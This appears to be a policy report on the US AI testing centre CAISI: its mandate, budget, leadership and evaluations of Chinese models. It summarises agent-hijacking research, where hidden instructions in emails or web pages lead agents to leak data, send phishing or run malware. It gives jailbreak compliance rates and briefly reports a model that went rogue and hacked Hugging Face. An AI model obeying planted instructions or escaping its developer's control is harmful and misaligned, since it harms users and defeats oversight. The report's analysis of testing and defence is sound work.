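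No one knows how Chinese firms would have fared without the 2023 rule. Accounts of DeepSeek's success leave out the firms that gave up on generative AI after reading the requirements, and one of them might have done better. China was also catching up at the time, and a follower can copy methods that others have shown to work, so a few months' delay may hurt it less than it would hurt the leader. This supports the American opponents of regulation, because the United States is in the lead.

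The only recent case of a government halting a frontier model on safety grounds is the suspension of Fable 5, which the administration ordered despite opposing strict rules. The model was unavailable for less than three weeks. Nobody has shown that a Chinese company gained ground in that time, but so short an interruption is weak evidence of how a permanent testing regime with the power to refuse approval would affect competition.

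## The US safety institute and its turn to standards and security

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign users in June 2026, it already employed a team of scientists to find out what frontier models can do. The Biden administration had announced the team as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the week of the Bletchley Park summit. The institute has since been renamed twice, and its mandate has changed once.

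### A body with three names

The institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards for industry. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, the institute was originally meant to lead American efforts on AI safety and trust, which included evaluating advanced models. It had no regulatory power. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* records that OpenAI and Anthropic signed formal agreements with the institute in August 2024, and that it carried out the first joint evaluation with the British government, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

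The Trump administration kept the testers but gave them a different purpose. At an awards ceremony in May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people want somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The next month he turned the institute into CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", though he gave the centre a mandate built largely around national security.

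Trump's dislike of the word "artificial" led to the second renaming. In September 2026 he signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. By 12 October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the June 2025 tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The older name is still clearer because the centre has done most of its work since 2025 as CAISI.

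Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee unanimously approved a bill in June 2026 that would write the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The new name would restore the centre's old initials.

### What Lutnick dropped and what he added

The table compares the institute's aims and practice under Biden with the tasks that Lutnick set in June 2025.

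| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023 to early 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lead US work on AI safety and trust | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Standards | Develop ways to measure AI safety, with advice from companies and universities | Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards |
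| Tests | Evaluate advanced models | Lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones such as cyber, biological and chemical threats |
| Rival countries | Not a stated focus | Assess US and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition; look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems |
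| Other US agencies | Share expertise on testing | Develop and run tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies |
| Other governments | Run joint tests and support shared research | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of US technology and ensure US "dominance" of AI standards |

The centre's stated purpose no longer included the words "safety" and "trust", but much of the related work continued. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed the 2025 change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). His description was accurate for the work on biological, chemical and cyber risks.

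The word "demonstrable" is a more serious restriction. It favours dangers that testers can already show over those that researchers only predict. In 2025, a model escaping its developer's control was mostly a prediction. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the House bill, calling the episode a "loss of control" that showed how urgent CAISI's work was. The centre has since issued practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, which NIST lists among its recent publications. It could do this without new instructions because the mandate's list of risks begins with "such as".

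The new search for backdoors covers only adversaries' systems, but according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, the centre also studies whether hostile actors could tamper with the data used to train American models. The assessments of international competition may be used directly in trade policy, because Lutnick's statement also directs CAISI to coordinate with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Both are part of the Commerce Department, so an assessment of a Chinese model can reach the officials who decide which chips China may buy without going through another department.

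The clause on foreign regulation is aimed at least as much at US partners as at China. The European Union, which has the best-known AI law in the West, belongs to the network of safety institutes that the United States convened in 2024. The same US body is now supposed to test models with European officials while resisting European rules.

### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI can't require anyone to submit a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements for testing. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allow evaluation before and after a model's release, as well as joint research. Officials had also renegotiated CAISI's existing partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

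The developer then gives CAISI access to the model, often in a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. A commercial model will usually refuse to help with a nerve agent, and a tester who gets only refusals learns how well the model has been trained to refuse, but not whether it knows the chemistry. The government needs to know what the model can do without its safeguards because users sometimes find ways around refusals, and someone who steals the model may be able to remove them. But tests with weakened safeguards overstate the danger that an ordinary user poses, so a full assessment also needs tests with the safeguards on.

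Specialists from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Classified testing matters most for weapons, because an evaluator may need secret knowledge to tell whether a model's answer is correct, and the test questions themselves could help an attacker.

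The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explains that a model's performance increasingly depends on the software around it, so besides running the questions, testers have to try different set-ups to find out the most the model can do. They may then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed.

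After an evaluation, CAISI shares information with the developer, which may improve its product in response but isn't required to. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total shows that companies cooperate, but not how often a test led one to fix something or delay a release. Outsiders can't repeat the tests on unreleased models.

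CAISI's mandate puts it in charge of the government's unclassified evaluations, while the June 2026 order assigned classified assessments of AI models' hacking ability to the NSA.

Some of CAISI's research is public and useful to anyone who runs an AI agent, wherever the model comes from. One example, which the old Safety Institute could also have published, is NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. It describes a study of "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that an agent reading it will, for example, send out its user's private data. CAISI worked on the study with the security company Gray Swan, the British institute and several frontier developers. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. Some models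 resisted far better than others, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, while the reverse was much less common.

Like CAISI, a consortium of outside organisations that advises NIST has dropped "safety" from its name. It began in 2024 as the AI Safety Consortium and grew to about 280 members. In 2026 NIST renamed it and gave it six working groups, whose subjects still include risks, bias, and chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so it is hard to say what the renaming has changed.

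### A budget one-sixth the size of Britain's

Lee and Hedlin, writing in Delo, put CAISI's yearly budget at $15 million and that of Britain's AI Security Institute at nearly $90 million. The American figure includes up to $10 million that Congress appropriated for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before. According to the Institute for Progress, the other $5 million comes from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. Mint's *AI oversight* gives the British budget as about £66 million (nearly $90 million) and compares it with the $10 million appropriation alone.

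The gap in resources is probably smaller than the gap in budgets. When experts from the Energy Department or the intelligence agencies help with a CAISI test, their own agencies normally pay them. But borrowed experts have other jobs, and CAISI struggles to hire its own. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July that the people it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. The Institute for Progress estimates that one technical specialist costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $15 million would pay for roughly 40 specialists if the centre spent nothing on computing or anything else.

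There is little agreement on the right amount:

- The House bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Obernolte thinks the true need is closer to $100 million, and proposed that figure before withdrawing it until the bill is ready for a vote.
- The White House asked for $27 million for 2027. Of this, $16 million would expand the centre's work, including faster tests of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress at home and abroad.
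- The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan asks of it. About $26 million would cover basic tests, with limited capacity to work with industry or foreign partners.
- Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger centre with its own high-security computing, at $67 million to $155 million a year plus the cost of setting it up.

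The last two figures come from groups that campaign for a bigger centre, but the White House request, which officials prepared before Anthropic announced Mythos, is nearly double the present budget. Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget. The government is running on a stopgap funding law that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The British government announced a further £120 million for its institute in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

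### Who runs it

Collin Burns was CAISI's director for four days in the spring of 2026. The Washington Post, as cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, reported that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk weeks earlier. It is reasonable to worry about someone testing a former employer's products, but recusal is the usual remedy, and a rule against hiring from frontier developers would exclude many of the people who know the models best.

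Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over in April and resigned in July. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counted him as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. The Commerce Department gave no reason for his resignation, but *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. Fall resigned days after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, which revived an argument inside the administration about restricting Chinese AI. Nobody has produced evidence that this argument led him to resign. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while he looked for a permanent director.

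By then the director may no longer have been fully in charge. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information, says that around April Lutnick invited two White House officials, Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

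Cairncross was also removed within weeks. Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the job, a person familiar with the change told the Wall Street Journal, in an account carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, temporarily took over his post, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. If the post came with Cairncross's share in managing the centre, Clayton now also helps direct the government's main civilian testers.

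### The international network

In November 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists delegates from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. France is also a founding member. The delegates pledged $11 million for research on protection against fraud and sexual deepfakes, and ran a joint test of a model in several languages. When two institutes get different results, a shared test like this can show whether the model behaves differently in, for example, Korean and English, or whether the institutes' methods differ.

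China was not among them, although it had signed the Bletchley declaration a year earlier. All the founders were American allies or partners. China may have been absent because it had no equivalent institute to send, since CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart that Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe, launched only in February 2025. But the founding members had admitted Kenya, which has no frontier developers, so technical weight was clearly not the condition for joining.

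The network later changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, dropping the word "safety". It has since published key practices and open questions on measuring AI systems. Measurement is a narrower topic than which risks governments should worry about, and it is easier for members who disagree about regulation to work on together.

Britain made a similar change of vocabulary. It had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute by March 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* described a "renewed security focus". But the British institute's security work has continued to include human control over AI. In July 2025 it started a fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. The Department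 for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the fund at over £15 million, more than CAISI's whole budget, and lists Canada's safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the backers, but not CAISI.

The network has so far done technical work. It makes no rules, and its published results look like measurement science. A method for testing a model in several languages, for example, would be as useful to Chinese testers as to Japanese ones. But the membership looks more like a bloc, and Lutnick's instruction to ensure American dominance of standards gives the United States a reason to use it as one. The network could no longer be described as a purely technical body if it started to endorse American findings about Chinese models or required members to adopt American standards.

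### The argument over the turn to security

The centre probably still exists because national security gave it a purpose that both American parties accept. Trump cancelled much of Biden's AI policy but kept the centre. Obernolte, who wants a permanent body so that each new administration doesn't "spin up a brand-new agency", won every vote on his committee. Early in 2026 Kratsios wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards, which he called "what NIST is really good at", but by July, after Mythos, he was asking Congress for money to recruit people for "the important work of testing and evaluation".

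A security mandate also brings access to classified knowledge of weapons. Without that knowledge, even excellent private evaluators may be unable to check a model's answers against it. Officials need the test results too. The Institute for Progress says that weeks after Anthropic released Mythos to selected users, the agency that protects American infrastructure from cyberattacks still didn't have access to it. A respected testing centre inside government could have told that agency about the model's capabilities, even if the agency couldn't use the model itself.

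The shift has made CAISI less independent in practice. It has never been independent in law, but under Biden its scientists worked for a standards agency with a reputation for staying out of politics. The White House has since removed one director over a past employer and has planned to move senior staff into the White House. CAISI also has to judge industry's products while serving as industry's main contact, and to judge Chinese products while helping America win. This doesn't prove that any of its findings are wrong, but a tester who concluded that an American model was too dangerous to release, or that a Chinese one was safe to buy, would be giving unwelcome news to the people who decide whether the tester keeps the job.

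The word "dominance" in CAISI's mandate gives even friendly governments grounds to be suspicious of its work, and its small budget gives them a practical reason to turn to the UK instead. CAISI's classified tests make it valuable to American officials but do little to persuade a ministry in Kenya or Indonesia, which can't see the questions or the answers.

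## US government tests of Chinese models

CAISI published at least six assessments of Chinese AI models in the year from September 2025. The first covered the company DeepSeek, and the commerce secretary declared American victory when it came out. In May 2026 the centre estimated that China's best model was about eight months behind the American frontier, and in July the centre and its British counterpart tested another model's hacking ability.

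### DeepSeek in September 2025

For the first report, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It ran them on 19 benchmarks, or fixed sets of scored tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every test. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

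In CAISI's hijacking tests, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. The ratio alone does not show how often such attacks succeed, because it could reflect rates of 12 percent and 1 percent or 60 percent and 5 percent.

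CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of them and the American reference models with 8 percent. This matters less than the hijacking result for anyone deciding whether to use DeepSeek, because a hijacked agent harms the company that runs it, while a jailbroken model helps its user harm somebody else. The 94 percent figure shows how easy casual misuse was. A determined criminal doesn't need a jailbreak, since people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, as CAISI acknowledged in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

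CAISI tested for censorship with 190 politically sensitive questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This is unsurprising, since China has its own pre-release tests on sensitive subjects. But the effect depends heavily on language. In November 2025, CAISI put a larger set of questions to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These figures are more useful to a ministry in Mexico or Egypt than the fourfold ratio.

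CAISI also found DeepSeek more expensive to use. One American model did similar work for 35 percent less on average across 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini, a small, cheap model.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement on the report went well beyond these results. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that this weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from one Chinese company, but Lutnick's warning would also cover untested French or South Korean models. He called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the term "adversary AI" to the report itself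 rather than to Lutnick.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

DeepSeek previewed its V4 model in April 2026, and CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of the Pro version on 1 May, this time without a statement from Lutnick. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. It had committed to them in advance, so it could not pick tests by their results, and it checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier according to DeepSeek's figures, but CAISI rated it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

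The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

| Benchmark and field | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | No | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
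| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| **Overall ability, in points** | | **1,260** | **999** | **749** | **800** |

The points in the last row come from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Percentage scores from different exams are hard to compare because one exam may be harder than another. Item response theory uses the record of which students solved which questions to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

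It uses the simplest version of the theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones, and gave each of the five fields equal weight. On the scale it used, a model succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

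The formula is easier to use with odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A model's odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where gaining a fixed number of points always multiplies the odds by the same factor.

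In May, CAISI said a model's odds of solving a task triple with every 200 points. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. On that basis, GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. In its July report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI said the odds rise tenfold with every 400 points, which is about 3.16 times for every 200. The May figure was therefore probably rounded, and the ratio between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro is nearer 14. Each score also has a margin of error of 28 points, so the ratio could be anywhere from roughly 11 to 18.

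How much 14 times higher odds raise GPT-5.5's success rate depends on how often V4 Pro already solves the task. Under the statistical model, if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 60 percent of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99.6 percent, a difference few users would notice. The same gap in ability can therefore look very large on hard tests and almost disappear on easy ones, as it does in the three mathematics rows.

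CAISI converted points into months by plotting each country's best models by release date and fitting a trend line to each set. The American line was about eight months ahead, which is consistent with V4 Pro matching GPT-5. The plot covers only publicly released models, so it excludes any that laboratories in either country were using only in-house.

The method also assumes that ability is a single quantity. V4 Pro equalled GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but solved fewer than half as many hacking tasks. The eight-month average doesn't describe either result, and the hacking result is more useful to a government worried about cyberattacks.

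### Kimi K3 and the British partner

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The assessment covered only hacking.

The main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to making it run the attacker's own code. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. K3 never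 reached the last stage, which gives an attacker control of the target, while the American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The agencies also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, since the simulation had no defenders, had no penalty for setting off alarms, and contained a route its designers had deliberately left open.

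K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which remain on in the public versions, so the scores compare ability and provide little evidence of which model is more useful to a criminal. Anyone who downloads K3 avoids the kind of filters that a subscriber to a stronger American model has to get past.

The agencies called their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate was less certain than those for other models.

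### Objections to CAISI's methods

Two of the three widest gaps in the V4 Pro table come from tests that outsiders cannot repeat. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 percentage points on PortBench, which CAISI built, and by 33 on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2. It trailed by an average of 4 points on the six public tests of software, science and mathematics. A sceptic could argue that China's eight-month lag appears mainly on questions that only American testers and their partners can see.

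CAISI has good reason to keep some tests private. Public questions leak into training data, so a model can score well by having seen the answers, and developers can tune their products to the best-known benchmarks. The widest gap, 39 points, was on a public benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, though CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score there from a subset of the tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, not the US government, made ARC-AGI-2.

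Still, V4 Pro's drop on private tests does not prove that DeepSeek trained on the public ones. V4 Pro fell from 74 percent on SWE-Bench Verified to 44 percent on PortBench, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini fell slightly further, from 73 to 41. Either both companies' models had seen the public questions or PortBench is harder for models of that class. CAISI promised in May to publish a detailed description of PortBench, which would help outsiders judge between these explanations. CAISI could also let a trusted laboratory in a third country run the test under a confidentiality agreement.

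The cost comparison is limited in a different way, because it includes only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the small unit of text by which companies bill. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a customer would save by using V4 Pro instead of GPT-5.5.

The filter's price criterion made the comparison harder for DeepSeek, because it removed the expensive American models that would have made V4 Pro look cheapest. The quality criterion may have helped DeepSeek, because V4 Pro did best on public benchmarks and CAISI may have excluded some cheap American models that would have matched it on private ones. V4 Pro still cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. The Commerce Department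 had used DeepSeek's higher cost as a headline finding in 2025. If CAISI had only wanted to make China look bad, it could have left cost out in 2026.

The choice of comparison models matters even more in the Kimi K3 assessment, which does not name the American models that averaged 76.2 percent on ExploitBench. CAISI had named its reference models in the GLM-5.2 report two weeks earlier. On the same benchmark, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Opus 4.8 scored 38. K3's 32 percent is six points below Opus 4.8's score, though the comparison is rough because GLM-5.2 itself scored 21 percent in one report and 24 in the other. A similar comparison is possible for the network test, The Last Ones. According to Digital Today, the British institute had found that GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts. K3 completed it once.

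Officials who want to know whether China has matched the most dangerous American models are right to compare K3 with the strongest ones. A company choosing between products would want to know which models those were. The agencies could have met both needs by publishing each model's name and score.

The 2025 report also mixed safety findings with claims about national performance. Its summary described DeepSeek as behind in "performance, cost, security and adoption", although DeepSeek's market share has no bearing on whether its agents leak passwords. The adoption finding was also odd, because the same summary noted that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

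CAISI has since become more careful. The GLM-5.2 report has separate chapters on capability, agent security and safeguards, and presents Z.ai's claims alongside CAISI's results. It found that publicly available hijacking attacks never worked on GLM-5.2, and that the model held out longer against attacks tailored to it than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American ones. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower. The twelvefold hijacking figure from 2025 applies only to certain DeepSeek models and does not describe Chinese AI in general.

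### Independent measures of the gap

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared CAISI's report on V4 Pro with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models by combining several tests. CAISI's trend lines showed the gap between the two countries widening, while the index showed it fairly steady. This could be because CAISI gives abstract reasoning a fifth of the total weight and uses private tests, and V4 Pro did badly on both.

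CAISI's later estimates of the gap were smaller than eight months. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December, and about as good at hacking as one from February. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September CAISI called the next version, GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. CAISI put that model about four months behind the leading American models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic's tests are consistent with that estimate. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos, which Anthropic had announced four months before GLM-5.3 came out. Anthropic competes with Z.ai,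 but it gains little by reporting that a free Chinese model nearly matches its own.

UK AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten months earlier. In September the software nonprofit Mozilla estimated the general gap between open and closed models at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but the research group Epoch AI had already reached a similar figure of four months. These are not strictly gaps between countries, though most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

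By late November, the Chinese position looked weaker. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese model 47, and cited an Epoch AI estimate that put the gap at six to seven months. On 1 September, the best open model had been three points behind the leader. Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index between those dates, which may explain some of the decline, but new American models had also appeared. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

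Chinese state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The size of such a gap depends on how hard the test questions are. If all the leading models score above 90 percent, for example, the gap can't be more than 10 points.

| Who measured, and when (2026) | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
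| CAISI, May | V4 Pro and the American frontier, five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | Open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September, in Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, September, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3, hacking | about 4 months |
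| China Daily, October | Top models of each country | about 3 percent |
| Epoch AI, November, in Ahmed | Chinese and American models, overall | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis, November, in Ahmed | Top models of each country, overall | 18 index points |

All the estimates given in months fall between four and eight, so CAISI's May figure is at the high end but close to the rest. New American models widen the gap and new Chinese ones narrow it, so the figure changes with each release. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks on one scale, much as CAISI's method does, so broad agreement between them supports the method. But both could share a flaw, such as too few tests of the work people want done.

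Chinese models can still lead on particular tasks. In November the Israeli company A Security tested how well seven models could find flaws planted in web applications. It built the applications for the test, so no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run, and GLM-5.3 was the only model to find each flaw at least once in three runs. Both matched or beat models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* cautions that this does not make Chinese models better in general. Each model ran inside A Security's own four-agent system, and the test included no Anthropic model. Finding a flaw in a web application is also a different skill from building an attack on a browser engine.

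A gap in months does not show where a model's ability came from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December, accepts six to seven months as the current gap but estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not follow closely after American ones. Following includes distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and copying methods that American laboratories have already proved. In the same week, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that policymakers should ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. CAISI's tests don't measure this, because they record what a model can do, not how much its developers could have achieved alone.

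### Who chose the tests, and who can check them

The tests openly serve a US national agenda. NIST presented the 2025 evaluation as a response to the AI Action Plan, and no Chinese developer requested one. There is still a safety reason to test these models, because people worldwide run them and the original developer can't recall downloaded copies.

CAISI publishes some comparable results for American models. The DeepSeek and V4 Pro reports list named American models beside the Chinese ones on the same benchmarks, while the Kimi K3 assessment gives only an average for unnamed American models. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also compared safeguards, with the American models' public protections switched on. But all these reports use the American models as a baseline, and in none of them did CAISI set out to list the faults of GPT-5 or Opus 4 for the people who use them. The British institute has published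 its own test of GPT-5.5, an American model. CAISI would look more even-handed if it gave an American release the same treatment as GLM-5.2, with a chapter on each kind of weakness.

Lutnick used the first findings to tell buyers to avoid foreign AI. The later reports contain no such advice, and the assessment of K3 gave people who defend networks information about the model's capabilities four days before its weights were due for release. The capability gap has also entered the debate over how fast American companies should move. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. None had a clear answer. Without an agreed threshold, an eight-month gap can be used to argue for caution or haste, and measuring it more precisely would not settle the matter.

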